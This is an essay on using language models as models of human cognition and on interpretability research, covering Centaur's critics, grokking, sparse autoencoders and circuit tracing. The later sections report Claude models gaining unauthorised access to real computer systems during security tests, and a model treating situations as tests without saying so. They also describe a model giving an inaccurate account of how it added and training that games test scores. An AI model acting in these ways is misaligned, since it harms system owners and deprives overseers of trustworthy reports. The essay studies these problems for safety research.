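Even the best commercial models are far from matching people on everyday reasoning. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on topics such as blame, physical intuition and other people's beliefs. On the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. By comparison, one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers. Larger and newer models did better, but progress was far slower than on mathematics and coding.

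Individuals are harder to predict than averages. In the Psych-201 study, telling a model a participant's age, nationality and education hardly improved its predictions. Past behaviour works somewhat better. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each do several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When the model predicted choices about risk and delay from behaviour in an unrelated kind of task, its loss was 0.720 (lower is better), compared with 0.802 for Centaur. A slightly larger model with no training on human choices had a loss of 0.735, so the benefit of that training was modest.

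### Letting Centaur play alone

In most of these tests, the model sees everything a person has done so far and predicts only the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can do this well without capturing how the person chooses. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. She notices after a few losses and switches once. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of her last 99 choices right, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches.

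When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, it adapted to the change less than plain Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this pattern, although the task was in its training data. It also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data.

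Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played that second gambling task much as people do. Their *Nature* paper compared total winnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players picked the better machine. Their slot-machine results also come with a caveat, because they compared Centaur with data from a simple learning formula instead of real people. Still, sometimes failing to respond to 50 rounds of bad luck is a serious problem for a model of human learning.

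### Not even wrong

Many cognitive scientists had a more fundamental complaint. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argued that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, an article in Science (2025), reports that in two of their tests Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond.

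The limit of about seven digits is one of the main things a theory of short-term memory has to explain, and nothing in Centaur's design produces it. This objection holds even though the digits were still in Centaur's input, and a person looking at a list can read out 256 digits too.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue more generally that Centaur can't be wrong in the way a theory can. Theories such as ACT-R and Soar rule things out. For example, neither allows memories that get stronger the longer they go unused, so finding such memories in people would count against both. Centaur could learn to predict this pattern as easily as it learned to predict ordinary forgetting. And if its predictions failed, nobody would know whether the problem lay in the training data, the transformer or some of the 70 billion parameters.

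They also doubt that the brain scans add much, because anything that tracks what is happening in a task will correlate with activity in a brain doing that task. And they complain that the *Nature* paper didn't compare Centaur with any model built in ACT-R or Soar.

Binz accepts much of this. Asked whether Centaur points to a new theory of the mind, he told The New York Times (2025) that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He wants researchers to use it as a benchmark for theories. The published paper likewise says that turning the model into a unified theory is the next step. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier draft made a stronger claim. Some of the criticism fits that draft better than the final version.

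### Does it use the task at all?

Prediction could still be useful if it came from the right information, but Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur's didn't. They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did worse, but still predicted people's real choices better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

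That conclusion seems too strong. The rest of the text still showed a participant who was plainly not answering "J" every time, so anyone asked to predict the participant's next choice would also do well to ignore the instruction.

Oh and Gobet ran a more informative test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They removed different parts of the text and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

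| What the model saw | Share of its advantage left |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The same sentences, with vague words in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| Only the past choices | −26% |

The instructions matter little, but what people saw and won matters a great deal. The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing. They may have done so badly partly because the altered text was unlike anything in their training, so the table probably overstates how much the missing information helped. Still, the models weren't just continuing a pattern of button presses.

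The models ranged from 600 million to 14 billion parameters, and size mattered much less than one would expect from Centaur's design. Orr and colleagues had wondered whether 1.5 billion or even 500 million parameters might be enough. With a larger trainable correction, a 600-million-parameter model matched Oh and Gobet's copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. Training on human choices reduced the smallest model's loss by 0.203, and increasing the size to 14 billion parameters reduced it by only another 0.019.

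Model size mattered again on new kinds of experiment, where losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and the largest model in each family clearly had the lowest loss. So a small model can learn the patterns in 160 experiments, but what a larger model learned in pretraining helps it with unfamiliar ones.

Oh and Gobet propose using these models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. They don't regard any of the models as theories. If a theory has a loss of 0.60 and a trained network gets 0.45, people's choices contain regularities that the theory doesn't capture. If both get 0.45, there may be few regularities left to find. This method works only for experiments like those in the training data.

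### Learning from as much text as a child

Another way to make a language model more like a person is to train it on a human amount of text. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, or on at most 10 million. In the first year, the winning design scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried putting easy text before hard text, roughly as parents do, but this mostly didn't help.

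Entrants could train their models on the same text as many times as they liked, a kind of repetition no child experiences. The organisers of the 2024 challenge found that entries that used more compute generally did better, and in 2025 they limited everyone to ten passes through the training text.

Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. A network that picks up much of English grammar from 100 million words weakens that argument, although it doesn't show that children learn in the same way. Chomsky has also objected that language models would learn impossible languages, which no human community could speak, as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by rewriting the BabyLM text according to unnatural rules, such as putting a marker exactly four words after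 a verb. Small GPT-2 models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions.

A small model also allows experiments that nobody could do on children. English speakers say "a beautiful five days", which is odd, because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase of this kind from the BabyLM text and trained a model on what was left. The model still learned to prefer such phrases to scrambled versions. When they also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", it did worse. One hypothesis from these results is that people could learn a construction they hardly ever hear partly from related phrases.

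### Using AI to write the theory

Binz and colleagues give an example of how Centaur could help develop theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had liked each one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into a small program, which fitted people's choices better than the three rules in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

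The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule didn't. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting favourable ratings and trusting the best expert. The new model fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better) and is simple enough for a person to understand.

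This is the best argument for Centaur so far. It is only one example, and people chose which of DeepSeek's suggestions to pursue, but the method doesn't depend on the task. Oh and Gobet also cite a 2025 system by Rmus and colleagues in which a language model writes cognitive models as code. These models matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-written models.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, applied a similar idea to mistakes. They took wrong answers people had given to the coloured-grid puzzles of the first ARC test, along with a short program that solves each puzzle. They showed a language model the program and one person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits to the program that would produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the mistake exactly.

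This accounted for 49% of the wrong answers, with about three changed lines on average. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to select the least common object, but some people seem to have selected the one furthest to the right, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The programs for wrong answers were also shorter than the correct ones, by more than the editing method alone would cause, so people may settle for a simpler rule that nearly fits.

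Brown and VanLehn's catalogue of subtraction bugs took years to compile by hand. LeGris and colleagues produced a comparable set of programs for hundreds of much more varied puzzles. But a subtraction bug predicts what the same child will write on the next problem, whereas these programs were derived from answers people had already given. Two programs fitted a typical wrong answer, so the obvious next step is to test which one predicts the same person's mistake on a new puzzle.

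*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes automating nearly the whole research process. One program would design an experiment, a model such as Centaur would supply artificial participants, and another program would look for a theory of their behaviour. The proposal includes regular checks against real people, which are essential because, if Centaur explores less than people do, the process could otherwise produce a theory that fits Centaur's behaviour very well but not people's.

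### Reclaiming AI for theory

Van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), reject the idea that scaling could produce a model of the mind. They offer a proof that it is computationally intractable to find a program that behaves like a person using only examples of human behaviour. The computation required would grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

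The proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed, as Guerzhoy pointed out later that year. A problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable for the kind of data people produce, especially with a method whose inductive bias suits that data. Centaur isn't humanlike enough to refute the theorem, but its success makes the theorem a poor guide to what to expect from the next model.

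Their positive proposal is more persuasive. They want cognitive scientists to use AI as Newell and Simon did, to work out what a theory implies and whether a mind could carry it out. Suppose a theory claims that people pack for a trip by finding the best combination of 30 items. There are about a billion combinations, and someone who could consider a thousand every second would need 12 days to get through them. We can therefore conclude, without any data on packing, that people must be doing something else.

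### What would count as an explanation

The Transmitter uses Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse as its example of a model that both predicts and explains. Sodium flows quickly into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and together these flows produce the impulse. Each part of the equations stands for something in the cell, so the equations also apply to cases that Hodgkin and Huxley hadn't measured. For example, they correctly predict that the impulse will fail if a poison blocks the sodium channels.

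A scaled model could meet the same standard. Its builders would first have to commit to some human limits, such as a small working memory and only as much training text as a child's exposure to language, so that a wrong prediction would be evidence against those assumptions. Then they would have to identify the computation that produces a particular behaviour. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) calls linking a model's computations to the mechanisms of thought the central challenge. Suppose researchers found the part of Centaur that makes it explore unfamiliar options. They could weaken that part, record the resulting pattern of choices, and check whether people under time pressure show the same pattern. If they did, and did so again in a task that wasn't used to find that part, researchers could reasonably say that Centaur explains something about exploration.

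Centaur's size makes it hard to look inside, and nobody has done so. For now, the small program about product ratings explains more about people than Centaur does, even though it covers only one task and researchers used Centaur to help find it.

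## What can be understood about a system that was trained and not designed?

Someone who wants to understand an AI system may be asking why the training method works, what the trained system computes, or why it gave a particular output. For a child learning to subtract, the equivalent questions are why practice with corrections helps, what procedure she follows, and why she wrote 188 for 305 − 127. A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered. For example, biologists had a good theory of natural selection for about eighty years before anyone showed that bats find their way by echoes.

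The theories of scaling and generalisation try to explain why training works, and they are incomplete. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) doubts that researchers will have a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. But researchers can study what a particular network computes without such a theory, just as a teacher can find the mistake in a child's method without a complete theory of learning.

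### Marr's cash register

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the classic account of what it takes to understand a system that processes information. He argued that you need to understand it at three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which items are rung up, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as decimal digits with carrying. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which could be gears or a chip.

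A cognitive model starts from an explicit theory. Newell, Shaw and Simon based the General Problem Solver on a theory of how people solve problems, so they could revise that theory when the program didn't match a transcript of a student solving a problem aloud.

The developers of a language model can read every weight and list every multiplication, and they know they trained the network to predict the next token. But this objective covers all text, and it doesn't specify a procedure for subtraction or even require the network to have one. If the trained model subtracts correctly, its developers have to look for the procedure in the weights. Marr thought this was a hopeless way to study perception, and compared it to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. With a trained network there is often no alternative, because nobody wrote the theory down.

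Pachocki therefore describes AI as "grown more than designed". The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (虎嗅网, 2026) objects that people choose the loss function, the data and the training algorithm, and decide when to stop training, so talk of growing shifts responsibility away from them. Developers do design the training and are responsible for the result, but they don't design the procedures the network ends up using.

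But starting from a theory doesn't guarantee that people can understand the resulting system. XCON, one of the most successful expert systems of the 1980s, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, added missing parts and worked out where each part should go. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still did its job, but it had become so hard to modify that the company was rewriting it. A single rule was easy enough to read, but 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs, and no engineer can check by reading how a new rule will interact with all the others.

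If XCON put a part in the wrong cabinet, its engineers could list the rules it had applied, and each rule had a meaning that its author intended. Developers can also list the steps behind a language model's output, but for a single token from OpenAI's model with 116.8 billion parameters, the list would contain about 10 billion multiplications and additions, none of which means anything by itself. So although XCON was hard to understand as a whole, its individual decisions were fairly easy to explain, whereas a language model is hard to understand at both levels.

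AI developers are unusual in that they made the systems they can't explain and can measure everything inside them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That goes a bit far, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

### Addition on a circle

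Researchers can recover the whole procedure from the weights, at least for a small network. The best-known case involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. If they wrap at 113, then 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 parameters to do such sums. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network learned to get nearly all of them right, but it used a different method from those taught in school.

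The network begins by turning each number into an angle, which it represents by its sine and cosine. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113. If k is 1, the angle is like that of a hand pointing at mark a on a clock face with 113 marks. If k is 14, the hand moves 14 marks every time a goes up by one.

The network then adds the two angles by using the identities

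cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score by turning the hand back by c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it isn't.

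One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfectly exact, but some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. This network used five frequencies and added up the scores. For 70 + 60, with the frequencies weighted equally for simplicity, the scores of three possible answers are:

| Frequency (k) | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
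| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 scores nearly as high as 17. But 17 scores high at every frequency, while 25 scores low at some, so 17 clearly has the higher total.

Researchers can see patterns in almost anything, so testing an explanation matters as much as the explanation itself. Nanda and colleagues first showed that the weights contained little beyond what their explanation described. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six appeared significantly in the table that turns numbers into activity, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 units in the middle of the network, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency.

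Then they removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. When they blocked the ten signals (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) on their way from the middle units to the output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 the network would have scored by giving every answer the same probability.

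Knowing the procedure also helped explain a strange event in training. The network soon got all its training examples right but kept failing on new sums until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could track the procedure as it formed. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the trigonometric method until pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause, although the researchers couldn't have predicted when it would come. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to show that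 research on a network's internals can explain how it learns as well as what it has learned.

Nanda and colleagues explained their network at all of Marr's levels, but it helped that they already knew the network was adding. Multiplication shows that the analysis can easily go wrong even when the task is known. Researchers who looked for the same frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication found nearly all of them, which suggested a messier and less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the analysis. Dividing the powers of 3, from 3⁰ to 3⁵, by 7 leaves remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so if numbers wrap at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, you can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The networks similarly convert multiplication into addition and then add on a circle.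 When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

A network that looks incomprehensible may have a tidy procedure that researchers are describing in the wrong terms. That's encouraging, but they could fail for years without learning whether there was such a procedure to find. Explaining one network also doesn't guarantee that the same explanation will fit the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work showing that different training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different methods for the same sums, though it looks for a more abstract description that covers them all.

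The analysis took a lot of manual work for one task. OpenAI's openly released model has about half a million times as many parameters as the model analysed, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks it can do, let alone a formula for each.

### Features and circuits in language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly given up on reading individual weights. They look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

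Many single units in a trained network seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to understand one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose a network has to record whether a text is about cooking, law or football using only two units. It could set them to (1, 0) for cooking, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for football. A researcher who looked only at the first unit would find that it is negative for both law and football and wonder what they have in common. She could tell the topics apart by looking at both units, as long as each text has only one topic.

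A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds the original activity as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding the activity)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets the price of using more features. Without the second term, the answer would be ambiguous. The numbers (−0.5, 0.87) could mean law at strength 1, or they could mean cooking at 1, law at 2 and football at 1, which add up to the same thing. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the autoencoder prefers the first.

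In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, which a correlation alone could not show.

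To explain an answer, researchers need to know how some features produce others, as well as which features exist. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers in its Transformer Circuits Thread. One described a method called circuit tracing, and the other applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a feature-based substitute for parts of the model. For a single prompt, they drew a graph showing which features raised or lowered others on the way to the answer. They then changed some of those features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected from the graph.

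When asked for 36 + 59, the model followed two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one. People explain addition this way in the texts it was trained on, but the graph did not show the model using that method.

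Another example was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the feature for that word was already active before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. So a model trained to predict one token at a time had chosen its rhyming word several words ahead, which nobody could have learned from its training objective.

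The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these graphs showed only part of what the model was doing. They had picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure is not the share of Claude that people understand. The stand-in chose the same next token as the real model only about half the time, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours to analyse.

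Tracing works better when the question is narrow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the errors to features that detect harm, which combined with a refusal feature to make the model attend less to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

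This comes close to the explanation of why a child wrote 188. The researchers named a cause, removed it, and most of the mistakes went away. But they presented the work as a preliminary note, and it covers one kind of mistake in one fairly small model.

### Too many parts

Researchers who examine a long conversation without a narrow question soon have too many features to review. A sparse autoencoder lists the active features separately for each token, so even a short exchange can produce thousands or millions of entries, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a simple remedy of averaging the activity over a whole turn before looking for features.

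In one test, an open model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know. But averaging also loses detail. Another AI model using the features to pick out a given turn from ten succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

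Some researchers now doubt that so much unpacking is necessary. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had earlier helped draw attention to superposition. Cammarata audited an open model, Qwen3-32B, and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he's right, researchers could work with the neurons directly, and understanding a whole network would be more feasible than most have assumed, though Africa calls this a working hypothesis.

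In another piece of Goodfire's research, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work impressive but notes that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. The post also recalls that people originally wanted to reverse-engineer these models to anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations. Clean neurons only partly help with that, because a researcher infers a neuron's job from the texts on which she has seen it respond, and the label could be wrong for texts unlike those.

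The number of labels would also be large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, more than 260 times the number of rules in XCON, and XCON's engineers had the advantage of having written those rules themselves.

### What changed by the end of 2026

The leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to more practical work. In the team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues describe choosing problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measuring progress by experiment.

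Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have done things nobody wanted, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

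This work aims at something closer to what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A developer could catch a model misbehaving without knowing the full computation behind it, just as a doctor can notice a fever without being able to explain how the body regulates its temperature.

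One new method turns a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the second copy rebuilds the pattern accurately, the description must contain much of the information in it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test although its output didn't mention this.

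The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than accurate English, so a readable description can be false. The two copies could in principle use phrases as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and the descriptions did become more informative during training.

The easiest evidence to obtain is still the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It is better evidence than Claude's explanation that it carried the one, because Claude gave that explanation after answering, whereas reasoning written beforehand can help produce the answer. However, Pachocki and Lindsey both report that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the text shows less of what they compute. Investigators have often had little other evidence. Henry (2026) observes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the people who examined a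 serious incident involving AI agents that year relied mostly on what the agents had written, and that nobody seems to have looked at the model's internal activity.

### Is reliable prediction enough?

All this effort would be unnecessary if a good record were enough reason to trust a system. The statistician Leo Breiman came close to saying so in 2001, in the article from which Norvig took the "two cultures" of his title. Breiman thought of nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Statisticians in one culture assume a simple mechanism inside the box and estimate its settings, while those in the other treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts the outputs. He complained that almost all statisticians belonged to the first culture and often drew conclusions from models that predicted badly.

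One of Breiman's examples used the medical records of 155 patients with hepatitis. Logistic regression, which has readable weights, mispredicted survival in 17.4% of cases. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to read, was wrong in 12.3%, and the measurements that it identified as important were different. Breiman argued that a clear explanation is of little use if it comes from a model that fits the facts poorly.

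The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position for medicine in 2019. Doctors have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades because trials showed that it works, although they aren't sure why. London thinks they should also judge diagnostic software by careful testing, and shouldn't accept a less accurate program merely because they can follow its reasoning.

This is persuasive for a program that will handle the same kinds of cases it was tested on. But AI developers worry about how safely a system will act in conditions nobody tested. Breiman's theory has little to offer here because it assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution.

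If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That still allows about 300 failures in a million uses, which may be acceptable. But if one use in a thousand involves a kind of situation that the tests left out, the system could fail in all of those uses, adding 1,000 failures per million, and still have the same test record.

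The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people worry too much about the opacity of machine learning models. She thinks that whether a model can help us understand something in the world depends more on the evidence linking the model to it than on whether we can see inside the model. She compared two opaque networks, one that classifies photographs of moles and one that predicts diseases from hospital records. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected to skin cancer, so the first network can add to what they understand. They have much less evidence about what connects the patterns in hospital records to future disease, a gap Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

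She seems to be right about moles. The safety question is different because we want to understand the network itself, so not being able to see inside it is a real obstacle. Her idea is still useful, because link uncertainty comes back when researchers do look inside. Suppose they find a feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone in their transcripts, and label it "deception". Even if they can see the feature clearly, they can't rely on it as an alarm without evidence that it is also active when the model deceives someone in a new way.

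### Conditions nobody tested

Pachocki thinks generalisation is the basic difficulty in making AI behave well. He describes two main ways of training for good behaviour, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward a model for following stated principles while it learns to do tasks. This usually works, but how well depends on which situations the training covered. Developers can also build on the good conduct a model absorbed from its pretraining text. But if later training pushes the model hard enough towards difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to suit those goals.

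Something like this appears to have happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and gave the models internet access. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Existing tests had found both tendencies, and Anthropic had already described them, but this didn't stop the models acting on them when a test environment was misconfigured.

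Supporters of testing can point to successes such as Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as violating people's privacy. Claude improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable.

A better test score may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, an earlier Anthropic study from May 2026, gives an example. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test raised its score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour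 on the test to about zero and generalised better. Two models could therefore have similar scores for very different reasons. More varied testing, rather than inspection of the weights, exposed the difference.

If we knew the procedure a model was following, we could in principle work out what it would do with inputs it had never been given. Modular addition is the clearest case of such knowledge, but we need it least there because a computer can quickly try all 12,769 sums. We can't try every conversation with a language model, and we know its procedures in far less detail.

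Partial knowledge can also mislead. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane explained how aspirin relieves pain. Around 1980, doctors comparing sick children found that giving aspirin to those with flu or chickenpox was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Neither aspirin's long record of safe use nor Vane's explanation had revealed the danger. Similarly, researchers may correctly explain how a model plans a rhyme or refuses a question and still have no idea what it will do if given control of a company's servers.

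Looking inside a model is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". If researchers can explain only part of a model's activity, a dangerous procedure might be in the rest. But an investigator who finds that a model represents a situation as a test without disclosing it, and confirms this by a second method, has learned something important even if the other 99% of the model remains unexplained.

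虎嗅网 also points out that people can control something without being able to explain it, which is a good reason to limit what a model can reach. A model with no route to the internet can't attack anyone's server, whatever it is computing. But these limits only work if people set them up correctly, and the incidents of 2026 began partly because someone had not done so. Limiting access also means giving up more as customers ask for systems that act for them in the outside world.

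Pachocki's main hope is an automated AI researcher that works with people on the alignment problem. 虎嗅网 finds this circular, because it uses one system that nobody understands to help explain another. The objection is serious, but people can test an explanation even if they don't trust its source. For example, anyone can test the claim that a network adds by using five frequencies by removing those frequencies and measuring the loss. People could test an AI's explanation of another AI in the same way. But an accurate explanation of a large model may have millions of parts. Even if it passed every test, its readers could end up like XCON's engineers, who could read any rule but couldn't follow the whole system.
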